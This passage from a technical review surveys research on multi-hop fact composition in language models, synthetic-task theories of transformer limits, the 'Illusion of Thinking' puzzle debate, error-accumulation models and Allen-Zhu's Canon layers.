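Shi therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the vector toward the desired one. The three models then answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than they had with their original facts, although their training included no multi-hop questions. The two objectives from Balesni and colleagues' second repair did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, likely because they pulled the vector toward the word's form as an output or a raw input, and the middle layers use neither form.

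Because of the interventions, this is good evidence that fine-tuning stores the first fact in a form that the second lookup can't use well. The comparison with the original facts is less reliable, because a person's name and the head of their country may have appeared together in the pretraining text. The new facts also had to compete with old ones, while facts about invented people do not. Because the second fact was always natural, the experiment doesn't explain why models fail completely when both facts are invented.

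### Greenblatt's measurements on natural facts

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a test of larger and newer models. He wanted questions about natural facts that a model was unlikely to have memorized, so he connected facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but a text is unlikely to link the two.

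He started from facts with a numerical answer, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. He then used templates to link the number to another fact, such as which state joined the union in that position or who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in that year of the twentieth century. Further templates added a hop to the state's flower or motto, or to the winner's date of birth. A three-hop question might ask for the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death.

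The model had to give the answer immediately, and anything written before it counted as an error, apart from a few fixed phrases such as "answer:". In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model extra tokens at which to compute. Because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, the filler allows more work in parallel but no longer sequence of steps. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The results were as follows:

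| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 without filler | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4 in its best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |

All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

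Greenblatt designed his questions to guard against guessing and memorization. He built each template so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4's score on three hops is therefore no better than guessing, and Opus 4's is only slightly better. He left out facts that a model might recognize as a fixed phrase, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so asking for that president's birthday would hardly require two hops. He also never used the same type of template twice in one question, which excluded trivial loops such as the element whose atomic number is that of oxygen.

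A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors either, at least for Opus 4.5. It got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

Greenblatt didn't search training text for the entities appearing together, as Yang and colleagues had, but relied on the facts being unrelated. This seems adequate for most of his questions, because a model would have needed to see many strange combinations to reach 60% from memory. His questions also use numbers and years as bridge entities, and years were the type Yang and colleagues' models had done worst on. The scores are not directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the 5% figure reflected a permanent limit.

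The Gemini 3 Pro result has another weakness. Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the interface reporting it. He puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. The model's failure on four-hop questions supports his estimate, because writing out steps should have let it solve many of those too.

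### Agreement with the small transformers

The failure on two invented facts is expected given the experiments with small transformers. Both facts in Balesni and colleagues' test questions had appeared only on their own, and standard transformers trained from scratch usually failed in that case too. The training data also did little to encourage learning a general method. It contained 0.5 two-hop facts for each single fact in the demonstrated chains, whereas Wang and colleagues used 7.2 for each connected single fact in their main run, and their model still took a long time to generalize. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low, but note that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one.

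The half-natural success fits this explanation too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated Ye and colleagues' experiment and confirmed that a model can eventually use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second. In the half-natural test, the invented fact comes first. The second fact, such as Scala's release date, presumably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including texts that described the language without naming it right before the date. These would have given the model practice using the fact as a second hop. If this explanation is right, a natural first fact followed by an invented second one should be much harder, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that order.

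Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why forcing facts into the right layers didn't help Llama. When their model answered a single-fact question, its lower layers had already found the answer, and its upper layers only converted it into an output token. A linear formula predicted the result of this conversion almost perfectly, but it did much worse on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying them as internal vectors instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact. Llama's upper layers, by contrast, had learned the birth cities from text that contained the spouse's name, so they stored the facts in the right place but were not trained to retrieve them from the result of an earlier lookup.

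The largest models also combine facts more accurately when neither depends on the other. Wang and colleagues' transformer could compare two isolated values because it looked them up in parallel. Greenblatt found something similar when he asked models for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of an element and the age at which a composer died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right and Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. Accuracy fell to 36.0% and 7.3%, respectively, when the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that can't begin until the sum is ready. The facts in the two sets weren't identical, but such a large drop is hard to explain without the extra step.

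### Differences in data, training and architecture

The small transformers would be a poor guide to how often a large model can combine natural facts. A standard transformer trained on Wang and colleagues' data scored close to 100% on some types of question and close to zero on others. Gemini 3 Pro falls in between, probably because the facts it learned don't divide neatly into isolated and connected ones. Its training text may mention one fact in thousands of contexts and another in a handful.

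Greenblatt's results partly support this explanation. When he used facts he expected to be better known, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. But Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, so familiarity can't be the only factor. Larger models may also have room to store the same fact in both early and late layers. Google and Anthropic don't disclose enough about their models' data and design for outsiders to distinguish between these explanations.

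Small transformers in these experiments are also usually trained to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two objectives on questions whose bridge entity never appeared in a two-hop training example. They designed transformers that run their layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second round as an input token. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When the training covered every token, accuracy rose and then declined, although the model could still recall both facts. A method that works in an answer-only experiment may therefore fail under ordinary language-model training.

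The architecture of the newest models may also matter. Sharing weights between layers had let small transformers use isolated second facts, and Zhang and colleagues found that this worked with sentences about real facts from Wikidata too. Their looped model, which shares weights in this way, correctly answered 79% of the questions with an isolated second fact and 66% of those with two isolated facts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is reportedly a looped transformer.

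In an informal test, a user put 24 questions to Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each at least 20 times and checking that the models used no reasoning tokens. One question starts from a city, asks for the inventor after whom its airport is named, counts the letters in the surname and asks for the element with that atomic number. The other versions describe the city, Belgrade, in increasingly indirect ways:

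| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital along the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital along the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The user made up many of the questions for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers, though it may have skipped some of the steps. The test had too few questions for the percentages to be good estimates of Astra's general accuracy, but the difference from Sol is large. The user suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact, as it does in the small transformers. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general ability. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the two models may differ in much more than their architecture.

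## Generated questions put to small and large models

Researchers can generate questions of any length and give the same ones to small transformers and commercial language models. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) did this with 19 tasks in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* to find out which of seven mathematical theories best predicts what transformers can do.

### Three tasks and seven theories

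Three of the tasks show where the theories disagree. The parity task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The binary addition task is to add two numbers written in 0s and 1s.

In k-hop induction, the model starts at the last symbol of a string, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol and moves to the symbol right after it, repeating this k times. In "c d a b a c b a", the last symbol is a, and the previous a is followed by c, so the one-hop answer is c. For the second hop, the model finds the earlier c, which is followed by d, so the two-hop answer is d. This is like asking for the birth year of Ann's mother, except that the prompt contains all the facts needed.

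Each theory replaces the transformer with a simpler system whose limits mathematicians can study. Under most of these theories, a task counts as easy if the simpler system can solve it for inputs of any length. When nobody had worked out what a theory implies for a task, Altabaa and colleagues proved it themselves.

| Theory | Simplified picture of a transformer | Parity | Binary addition | k-hop induction |
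|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks out one earlier token | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| AC⁰ | A circuit of fixed depth made of AND, OR and NOT gates | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that test whether a weighted sum passes a threshold | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Attention only counts how many earlier tokens have some property | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| MPC | Many computers exchange limited messages in a fixed number of rounds | Easy | Easy | Easy |
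| BAPO | Only a little information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if flipping a single bit often changes the answer | Hard | Easy | No prediction |

For example, parity is easy under BAPO because a single bit, recording whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, summarizes everything the model has read. It is hard under C-RASP, which can count the 1s but can't determine whether the count is odd or even. C-RASP also can't look up a token by its content, so it can't express k-hop induction.

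The first six theories concern what a transformer can represent, meaning whether some choice of weights would solve the task. Only the sensitivity theory concerns whether training would find those weights. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, and the theory implies that solutions to such tasks are isolated. Slightly different weights give much worse answers, so training could miss a solution that exists.

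### What the small transformers learned

Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of size 8 to 256 and tested each on new inputs of the same size. In the second, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. In the third, they put the questions to five pretrained models, with inputs of size up to 128 and three solved examples in each prompt. They turned off written reasoning because the theories describe a single forward pass.

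A model passed if it reached 90% accuracy after a correction for guessing. If a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, the corrected score is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

Since b is 50% for parity, a model has to answer 95% of the questions correctly to pass. A task counted as easy if a model passed at the largest size. The grading was also generous because one success among five random starting points was enough in the first two experiments, and one successful model among five was enough in the third.

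The theories' predictions matched the outcomes this often:

| Theory | Same size as in training (19 tasks) | Longer than in training (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

C-RASP did best, but these counts favor theories that often predict "hard". Calling every task hard would have been right 11, 10 and 15 times, which beats every theory on the pretrained models. Altabaa and colleagues also found that predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". The tasks also overlap: one, two and three hops count as three tasks, so a theory that is wrong about chained lookups loses several points for one mistake.

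The small transformers failed at parity even on inputs of size 8. After training on 65,536 examples, the five networks correctly answered between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of those same examples. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a lookup table would have been enough to solve the task. The obstacle was therefore training, as the sensitivity theory implies, although three of the other theories had also predicted failure.

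In binary addition, the networks succeeded only on small inputs. On larger ones, accuracy rose with more data and varied widely between random starting points, which again suggests a difficulty in learning. The graded version required the networks to write the most significant digit first, which is usually harder. Other researchers have taught small transformers to do much longer sums by using better position encodings. The predictions for addition also concern a slightly different task, checking a proposed sum instead of producing one.

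The networks learned one-hop induction at every size, and 5 of the 27 designs extended it to inputs of size 256. They solved two-hop induction only at size 8 and never solved three-hop induction. Under all the theories that cover this task except C-RASP, it is easy for any fixed number of hops, so this looks like another gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn in training.

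However, each network in the first experiment trained for only 2,048 steps, without weight decay. The networks that grokked modular arithmetic or two-hop facts trained for far longer, so networks that would have generalized late had no chance to do so here. The results show what networks learn in a short training run and don't establish the limits of what they can learn.

Another test supports the view that learning was the problem. The small networks couldn't learn to say whether a particular link appeared in a list of links. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and trained the network to judge each link in turn. With these changes, at least one network passed at each size except 128, where the best scored 87%. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but it shows that the architecture could do the task.

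### Where pretrained models did worse

The small transformers beat much larger pretrained models on some tasks. They learned to determine whether at least half of the bits in a string were 1s, and to identify the symbol at a given position, for inputs of every size. Without written reasoning, the five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had some success on these two tasks with short inputs but failed as the inputs grew. The only tasks they handled well on full-size inputs were detecting whether a string contained a particular bit and whether a list contained a particular link. The small transformers had failed at the link task.

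The comparison is uneven, which affects how to interpret it. In the position task, each small network had a separate token for every position and trained on up to 65,536 examples of that task alone. A pretrained model had to relate an ordinary number in the prompt to a place in a list after seeing three examples. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, training data and training methods all affect what large models learn, and none of the seven theories covers these factors.

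With written reasoning at medium effort, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to the largest size tested, including parity and chained lookups. The exceptions were binary addition, the bracket tasks and one task that combined the bits at three given positions. Theory predicts the successes, because writing out steps lets a model do more computation than a single forward pass allows. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its remaining failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

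### From leaked tests to puzzles

Newly generated questions can also show whether a model's good score comes from memorized answers. In the clearest case so far, Wu and colleagues found that training with random rewards, which had raised Qwen's scores on a public mathematics test, did not reliably improve its scores on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) has since examined how this kind of training activates memorized shortcuts.

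A similar suspicion led researchers at Apple to use puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. On MATH-500, the two did about equally well when given the same number of tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and further ahead on the 2025 AIME.

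If the newer problems were harder, that would explain the growing advantage. But people scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the older problems during training. Since contest problems couldn't settle the matter, they turned to four puzzles whose size they could control:

| Puzzle | Goal | Shortest solution |
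|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first peg to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
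| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

### The reported collapse

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025 or before, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They drew 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, both kinds of model fell to about zero accuracy.

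Two further results made the paper controversial. The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most were far from their output limit. Including a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt also did not improve accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop general problem-solving skills and may face a fundamental barrier.

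The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On the Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had few examples to learn from. This weakens the case for using puzzles to avoid the effects of training data. A generator can produce a new instance, but the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and every large model has already seen its standard solution.

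### The replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the comment's first version contained errors that he later corrected.)

The most damaging objection is that the original test marked models wrong for not solving impossible River Crossing puzzles. The boat held three people in puzzles with more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1.

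Lawsen also points to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. Another user had recorded a model that stopped partway through a solution and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they did very well, but he had too few trials for reliable statistics.

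In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintain that the main finding stands. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes 127 or 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. With eight disks, the first error typically came around the 40th move. Most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color takes only 24 moves.

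This reply is largely convincing on the facts. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they could have run out of tokens, and suggests that they cut their answers short. That hardly explains early errors, because a model that understands the pattern and only shortens its answer should still get the first part right. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, in case a few unlucky choices had ruined long answers, and it failed at about the same puzzle size.

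Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common in training data that writing one shows little about reasoning. The same familiarity affects how to interpret their finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. If a model already knows the method, supplying it can't help, and the remaining difficulty is carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Failing at that is a real limitation, but it isn't the same as an inability to reason. Their interpretation gets some support from Checker Jumping, where supplying the algorithm didn't help either, even though the method is less well known.

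### Faith and Fate and the accumulation of errors

Dziri and colleagues had made a similar claim two years earlier in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They experimented with multiplication and with dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems, and suggested that transformers can't compute functions composed of many steps. They also argued that small errors make failure on long tasks almost inevitable. If a model gets each token right with probability p and can't correct itself, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. At 99.9% per token, a 10,000-token answer would be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts.

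The claim that models lack the necessary power does not hold for models that write out their steps, for the reason given above for GPT-5. Even within one forward pass, models failed at multiplication partly because of how they were trained, as Bai and colleagues showed with their running-sum objective.

The argument about errors has held up better, though not in its simple form. Raju and Netrapalli (2026, *A Model of Errors in Transformers*) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, dynamic programming, the Tower of Hanoi and reversing a list. They used about 200,000 prompts and let the models reason in writing. A constant error rate per token did not fit the results well.

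They propose that attention is slightly inaccurate for every token in the text and that these inaccuracies add up. The answer stays correct until the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, for example, the formula gives 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly, which could look like a sudden collapse of reasoning even though nothing about the model's method has changed.

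Raju and Netrapalli report a good fit on most tasks, systematic deviations on some and complete failure on one. The fit shows that gradual accumulation is enough to produce this kind of curve. It is much weaker evidence that attention causes the errors, because they did not look inside the models and a version of the formula that assumes independent inaccuracies fits about as well. The account also doesn't explain why Claude failed an 11-move puzzle after solving one with 31 moves, since it describes how accuracy changes within a task, not between tasks.

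### Longer problems and newer models

Current models are much more capable than those in the Apple study, but they can still fail on long problems when they work without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generated puzzles in which a model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is the product of a few input bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of active terms equal 1.

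Suppose the first term is known to be bit 1 times bit 2, and a model has to find the second, which is also the product of two bits. In one example, the input is 1101, the output is 0, and both terms are active. The known term contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The output of 0 means the total is even, so the unknown term must also be 1, and both of its bits must be among bits 1, 2 and 4. Further examples narrow this down to one pair. With 50 known terms, the model has to compute up to 50 contributions for each example before it can use the output.

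Koplow and colleagues gave the models the correct earlier terms at every step and asked only for the next one, so a mistake in one step couldn't affect later ones. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of known terms grew, though it took more terms for frontier models than for small ones. Accuracy did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

Koplow and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning outside the training distribution. But a question with more known terms also requires more routine calculation, while the method for finding the next term stays the same. Their result with code therefore fits the simpler explanation that models make mistakes in long calculations. They themselves cite OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that reasoning models can solve new kinds of problems.

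Whether to allow code depends on the purpose of the test. Shojaee and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to measure reasoning rather than correct answers. Someone who wants to know what a deployed system can do should allow code, because the system will be able to use it.

### What a generated test needs

The River Crossing mistake shows that checking moves is not enough, because a simulator can verify that each move is legal without detecting that no legal sequence reaches the goal. CLUTRR's generator avoids this problem by choosing the answer first and building the story around it. For puzzles, the experimenter can run a solver on every instance before giving it to a model.

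The reasoning and the answer also have to fit within the output limit together, and cut-off answers should be recorded separately. On binary addition with reasoning, between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's answers ran out of tokens, depending on the format. Altabaa and colleagues counted these as wrong but also computed the results without them. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some middle sizes, but would not have changed any grade.

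Scoring should match the instructions. Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be extremely hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt could waste effort on a requirement that wasn't scored. In the bracket tasks, Altabaa and colleagues asked for every symbol that could legally follow each part of a string, and marked the whole answer wrong if it contained a single mistake. They think GPT-5 probably failed because of this format rather than the nesting of brackets.

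A model can score well by guessing even when the questions are random. If each of 128 bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a string of all 1s will practically never occur, and a model that always answers "no" will look perfect. Altabaa and colleagues therefore made 1s common enough that half of the strings were all 1s. In three-hop induction with eight symbols, one of the hops usually has no earlier match, so a model that always answers "none" is right in 68% of cases, which would look like partial success without the correction for guessing.

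Testing at a single level of difficulty can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the level. The small transformers would seem capable of two-hop induction if tested only on strings of eight symbols, but incapable if tested only on longer ones. Each level also needs enough questions. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten still has about a 7% chance of failing 25 times in a row, so a score of zero in the Apple study doesn't always mean that the model never succeeds. Raju and Netrapalli usually took 200 samples per level, which makes it much easier to tell a steep decline from a complete collapse.

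Experimenters can also look for shortcuts before testing any model. Koplow and colleagues wrote simple solvers that used only the earlier terms, only the new examples or only part of both, and ran them on 2,000 generated formulas at each depth. Only the solver that used all the information kept finding the next term as the formulas grew.

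## Synthetic predictions checked in large-scale training

Developers have to choose a model's design before they train it, and trying every candidate at full size costs too much. Synthetic tasks are a cheaper way to choose, provided that the design that performs best on them also performs best in a large training run. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu compared several designs on five synthetic tasks. Part 4.2 tests some of the results in 64 much larger training runs on web text.

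### Five tasks for comparing designs

Each task isolates one skill, and small models train on it from scratch:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow up to 16 links through a list of pairs in the prompt and name the item at the end | Reasoning depth |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order | Reasoning breadth |
| Capo | Memorize invented biographies after seeing each one 100 times | Knowledge capacity |
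| Mano | Calculate nested expressions modulo 23 | Using stored knowledge |
| Lano | Write strings that obey a grammar with nested rules | Hierarchical structure |

In Depo, if a leads to c, c to d, d to b and b to a, then three hops from a lead to b. In Mano, the model might receive + × 5 7 − 3 9, which stands for (5 × 7) + (3 − 9). This equals 29, so the answer modulo 23 is 6. The prompt contains no multiplication table, so the model has to learn the results modulo 23 during training and recall them.

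The models have to answer without a chain of thought because Allen-Zhu wanted to compare what the networks can do internally. He left out long addition because a language model can pass it to a calculator. Llama3-70B got 452352 + 547647 wrong, which he attributes to a lack of practice. He also avoided length generalization because the results depend too much on the random seed.

Each design was trained on the same data for the same number of steps, at four model sizes and three levels of difficulty. The scores therefore measure how quickly a design learns a skill, and a design that fails might still succeed with more training.

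### Canon layers

Suppose a text mentions Ann Berg, and the word "Ann" appears again much later. To predict "Berg", a transformer has to find the word that followed the first "Ann". The vector at the first "Ann" contains nothing about "Berg", because "Berg" comes later. Transformers usually solve this with two attention layers. The first copies "Ann" into the vector at "Berg", and the second finds that vector when "Ann" appears again.

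Attention can search the whole text, which is far more than it takes to pass information to the next token. Canon layers do this directly. They replace each vector with a weighted sum of the vectors at the current token and the three before it:

h′ₜ = w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at token t, the four w are vectors of trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If one entry has the values 2, 0, 1 and 4 at the four tokens, and its weights are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.25, the new value is 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3. In practice, the model adds this sum to the original vector. The name comes from the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a fixed delay.

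Earlier designs already contained short sums of this kind, called short convolutions, usually inside the attention part of a layer. Allen-Zhu placed them before attention, inside attention, before the MLP and inside the MLP. This increased the small models' parameter count by less than half a percent.

Canon layers greatly improved transformers' performance on the synthetic tasks. On a version of Depo with up to eight hops, an ordinary transformer scored close to zero on four-hop questions, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-hop questions right. Canon layers also let transformers handle problems about 30% larger in Brevo and Mano, and raised knowledge capacity by 10 to 15%.

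The gain in depth is too large to be explained by saving one attention layer. Most of the benefit disappeared when only the first layer had Canon. In some runs, models with and without Canon learned one-hop questions equally fast and differed only from two hops on. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a network learns one hop first, then two, and so on. To learn each new hop, it has to adjust what its lower layers store at earlier tokens, and Canon gives the training signal a short route there. The learning curves fit this explanation, but other causes of faster learning could produce similar curves.

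Part 4.1 also covers linear models, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token, so they need less compute to process long texts. Gated linear attention (GLA) is the simplest of the three in the study. At each token, it fades its memory slightly and adds the new information. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) reads what its memory already returns and writes only a correction, and Mamba2 uses another update rule. With Canon layers, GLA could follow four hops instead of one and roughly matched the other two. But transformers with Canon could follow two to four times as many hops as any linear model with Canon.

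### The missing gain at 1.3 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common scale in university research, and most of the differences disappeared. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 4 percentage points apart on one benchmark and 9 points apart on a retrieval test. For ordinary transformers, any gain from Canon was too small to distinguish from this variation.

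Larger effects were still visible. Canon clearly improved both transformers without position encoding and GLA without its usual short convolution. Linear models were also worse than transformers at finding information in a passage.

### Sixty-four larger runs

Of the 64 runs in Part 4.2, 16 trained Llama-style transformers with or without Canon, and 48 trained linear models. The runs used rewritten web text from Nemotron-CC. Each configuration was trained at the two or three learning rates that had done best in an earlier search, so that poor tuning would not put the models without Canon at a disadvantage. One run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens cost about $100,000.

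For the transformers, Allen-Zhu reports these scores without and with Canon, taking the better of two learning rates:

| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
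| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |

The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model reached the final MMLU accuracy of the model without Canon. Allen-Zhu rounds the 28% at 8 billion parameters to "about 30%". That estimate is fairly stable, ranging from about 26 to 34% when he smoothed the curves or moved the target accuracy by a point. At 1.3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the estimate ranged from 21 to 46% when he moved the target. Canon layers also take time to compute, so with his first implementation, using 30% fewer tokens would have reduced training time by about 20%. A faster version adds only 2 to 3% to the time each training step takes.

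No run was repeated with another random seed. However, the run with Canon did better in all eight comparisons between runs with the same size, token count and learning rate. If Canon made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. In each setting, even the worst run with Canon had a higher benchmark average than the best run without it.

The Canon transformers also applied their position encoding to only a quarter of the entries in each attention head, because this had worked better on the synthetic tasks. The large runs therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the Canon layers and how much from the change in position encoding.

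On ten benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Canon model averaged about 63.6, slightly above the 63.2 of Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Most of this efficiency must have come from the data and the training settings rather than from Canon, because the same model without Canon averaged about 62.6.

### Whether the first test was too insensitive

Allen-Zhu argues that the earlier failure to find a gain was not evidence against Canon. In his view, the later experiment tested the same design but was sensitive enough to detect the gain.

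The small size of the gain supports him. At 1.3 billion parameters, Canon raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points after training on a trillion tokens, and a gain that small is easy to miss when scores on single benchmarks vary by several points between seeds. But an average over many benchmarks varies less, so that variation alone doesn't prove that the first test would have missed the gain.

The gain may also have been smaller in the first test. The later runs used better data and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu acknowledges that he can't say which made the difference. Canon might help more when a model is trained for longer, or when its training text contains more to learn. Distinguishing a smaller gain from an insensitive test would require training several seeds on 100 billion tokens of the better data.

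The first test was still informative because it could detect large effects, and it did detect them for the weaker designs. It found none for ordinary transformers, which suggests that any benefit at that scale was small but doesn't rule one out. A small benefit also fits the gain of about one point that appeared later.

### What the small models predicted

Part 4.2 compares its results with those from the synthetic tasks:

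| Finding on synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon improves transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every comparison |
| With Canon, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within the noise | Confirmed on the benchmark average |
| Linear models retrieve poorly from the prompt | Visible, but less convincing | Confirmed |
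| Linear models learn multi-hop questions more slowly | All near chance | Nearly all near chance |

The second finding is the most striking, because GDN has a more elaborate memory than GLA. In the large runs, Allen-Zhu gave the linear models equal-sized memories and divided their parameters in the same way. He also replaced a component of GLA and GDN with a much smaller one and used the freed parameters elsewhere. GDN led GLA by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the benchmark average without the extra Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points at every size once the layers were added. GDN still led by one point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Much of the benefit of GDN's correction rule may therefore come from moving information between neighboring tokens.

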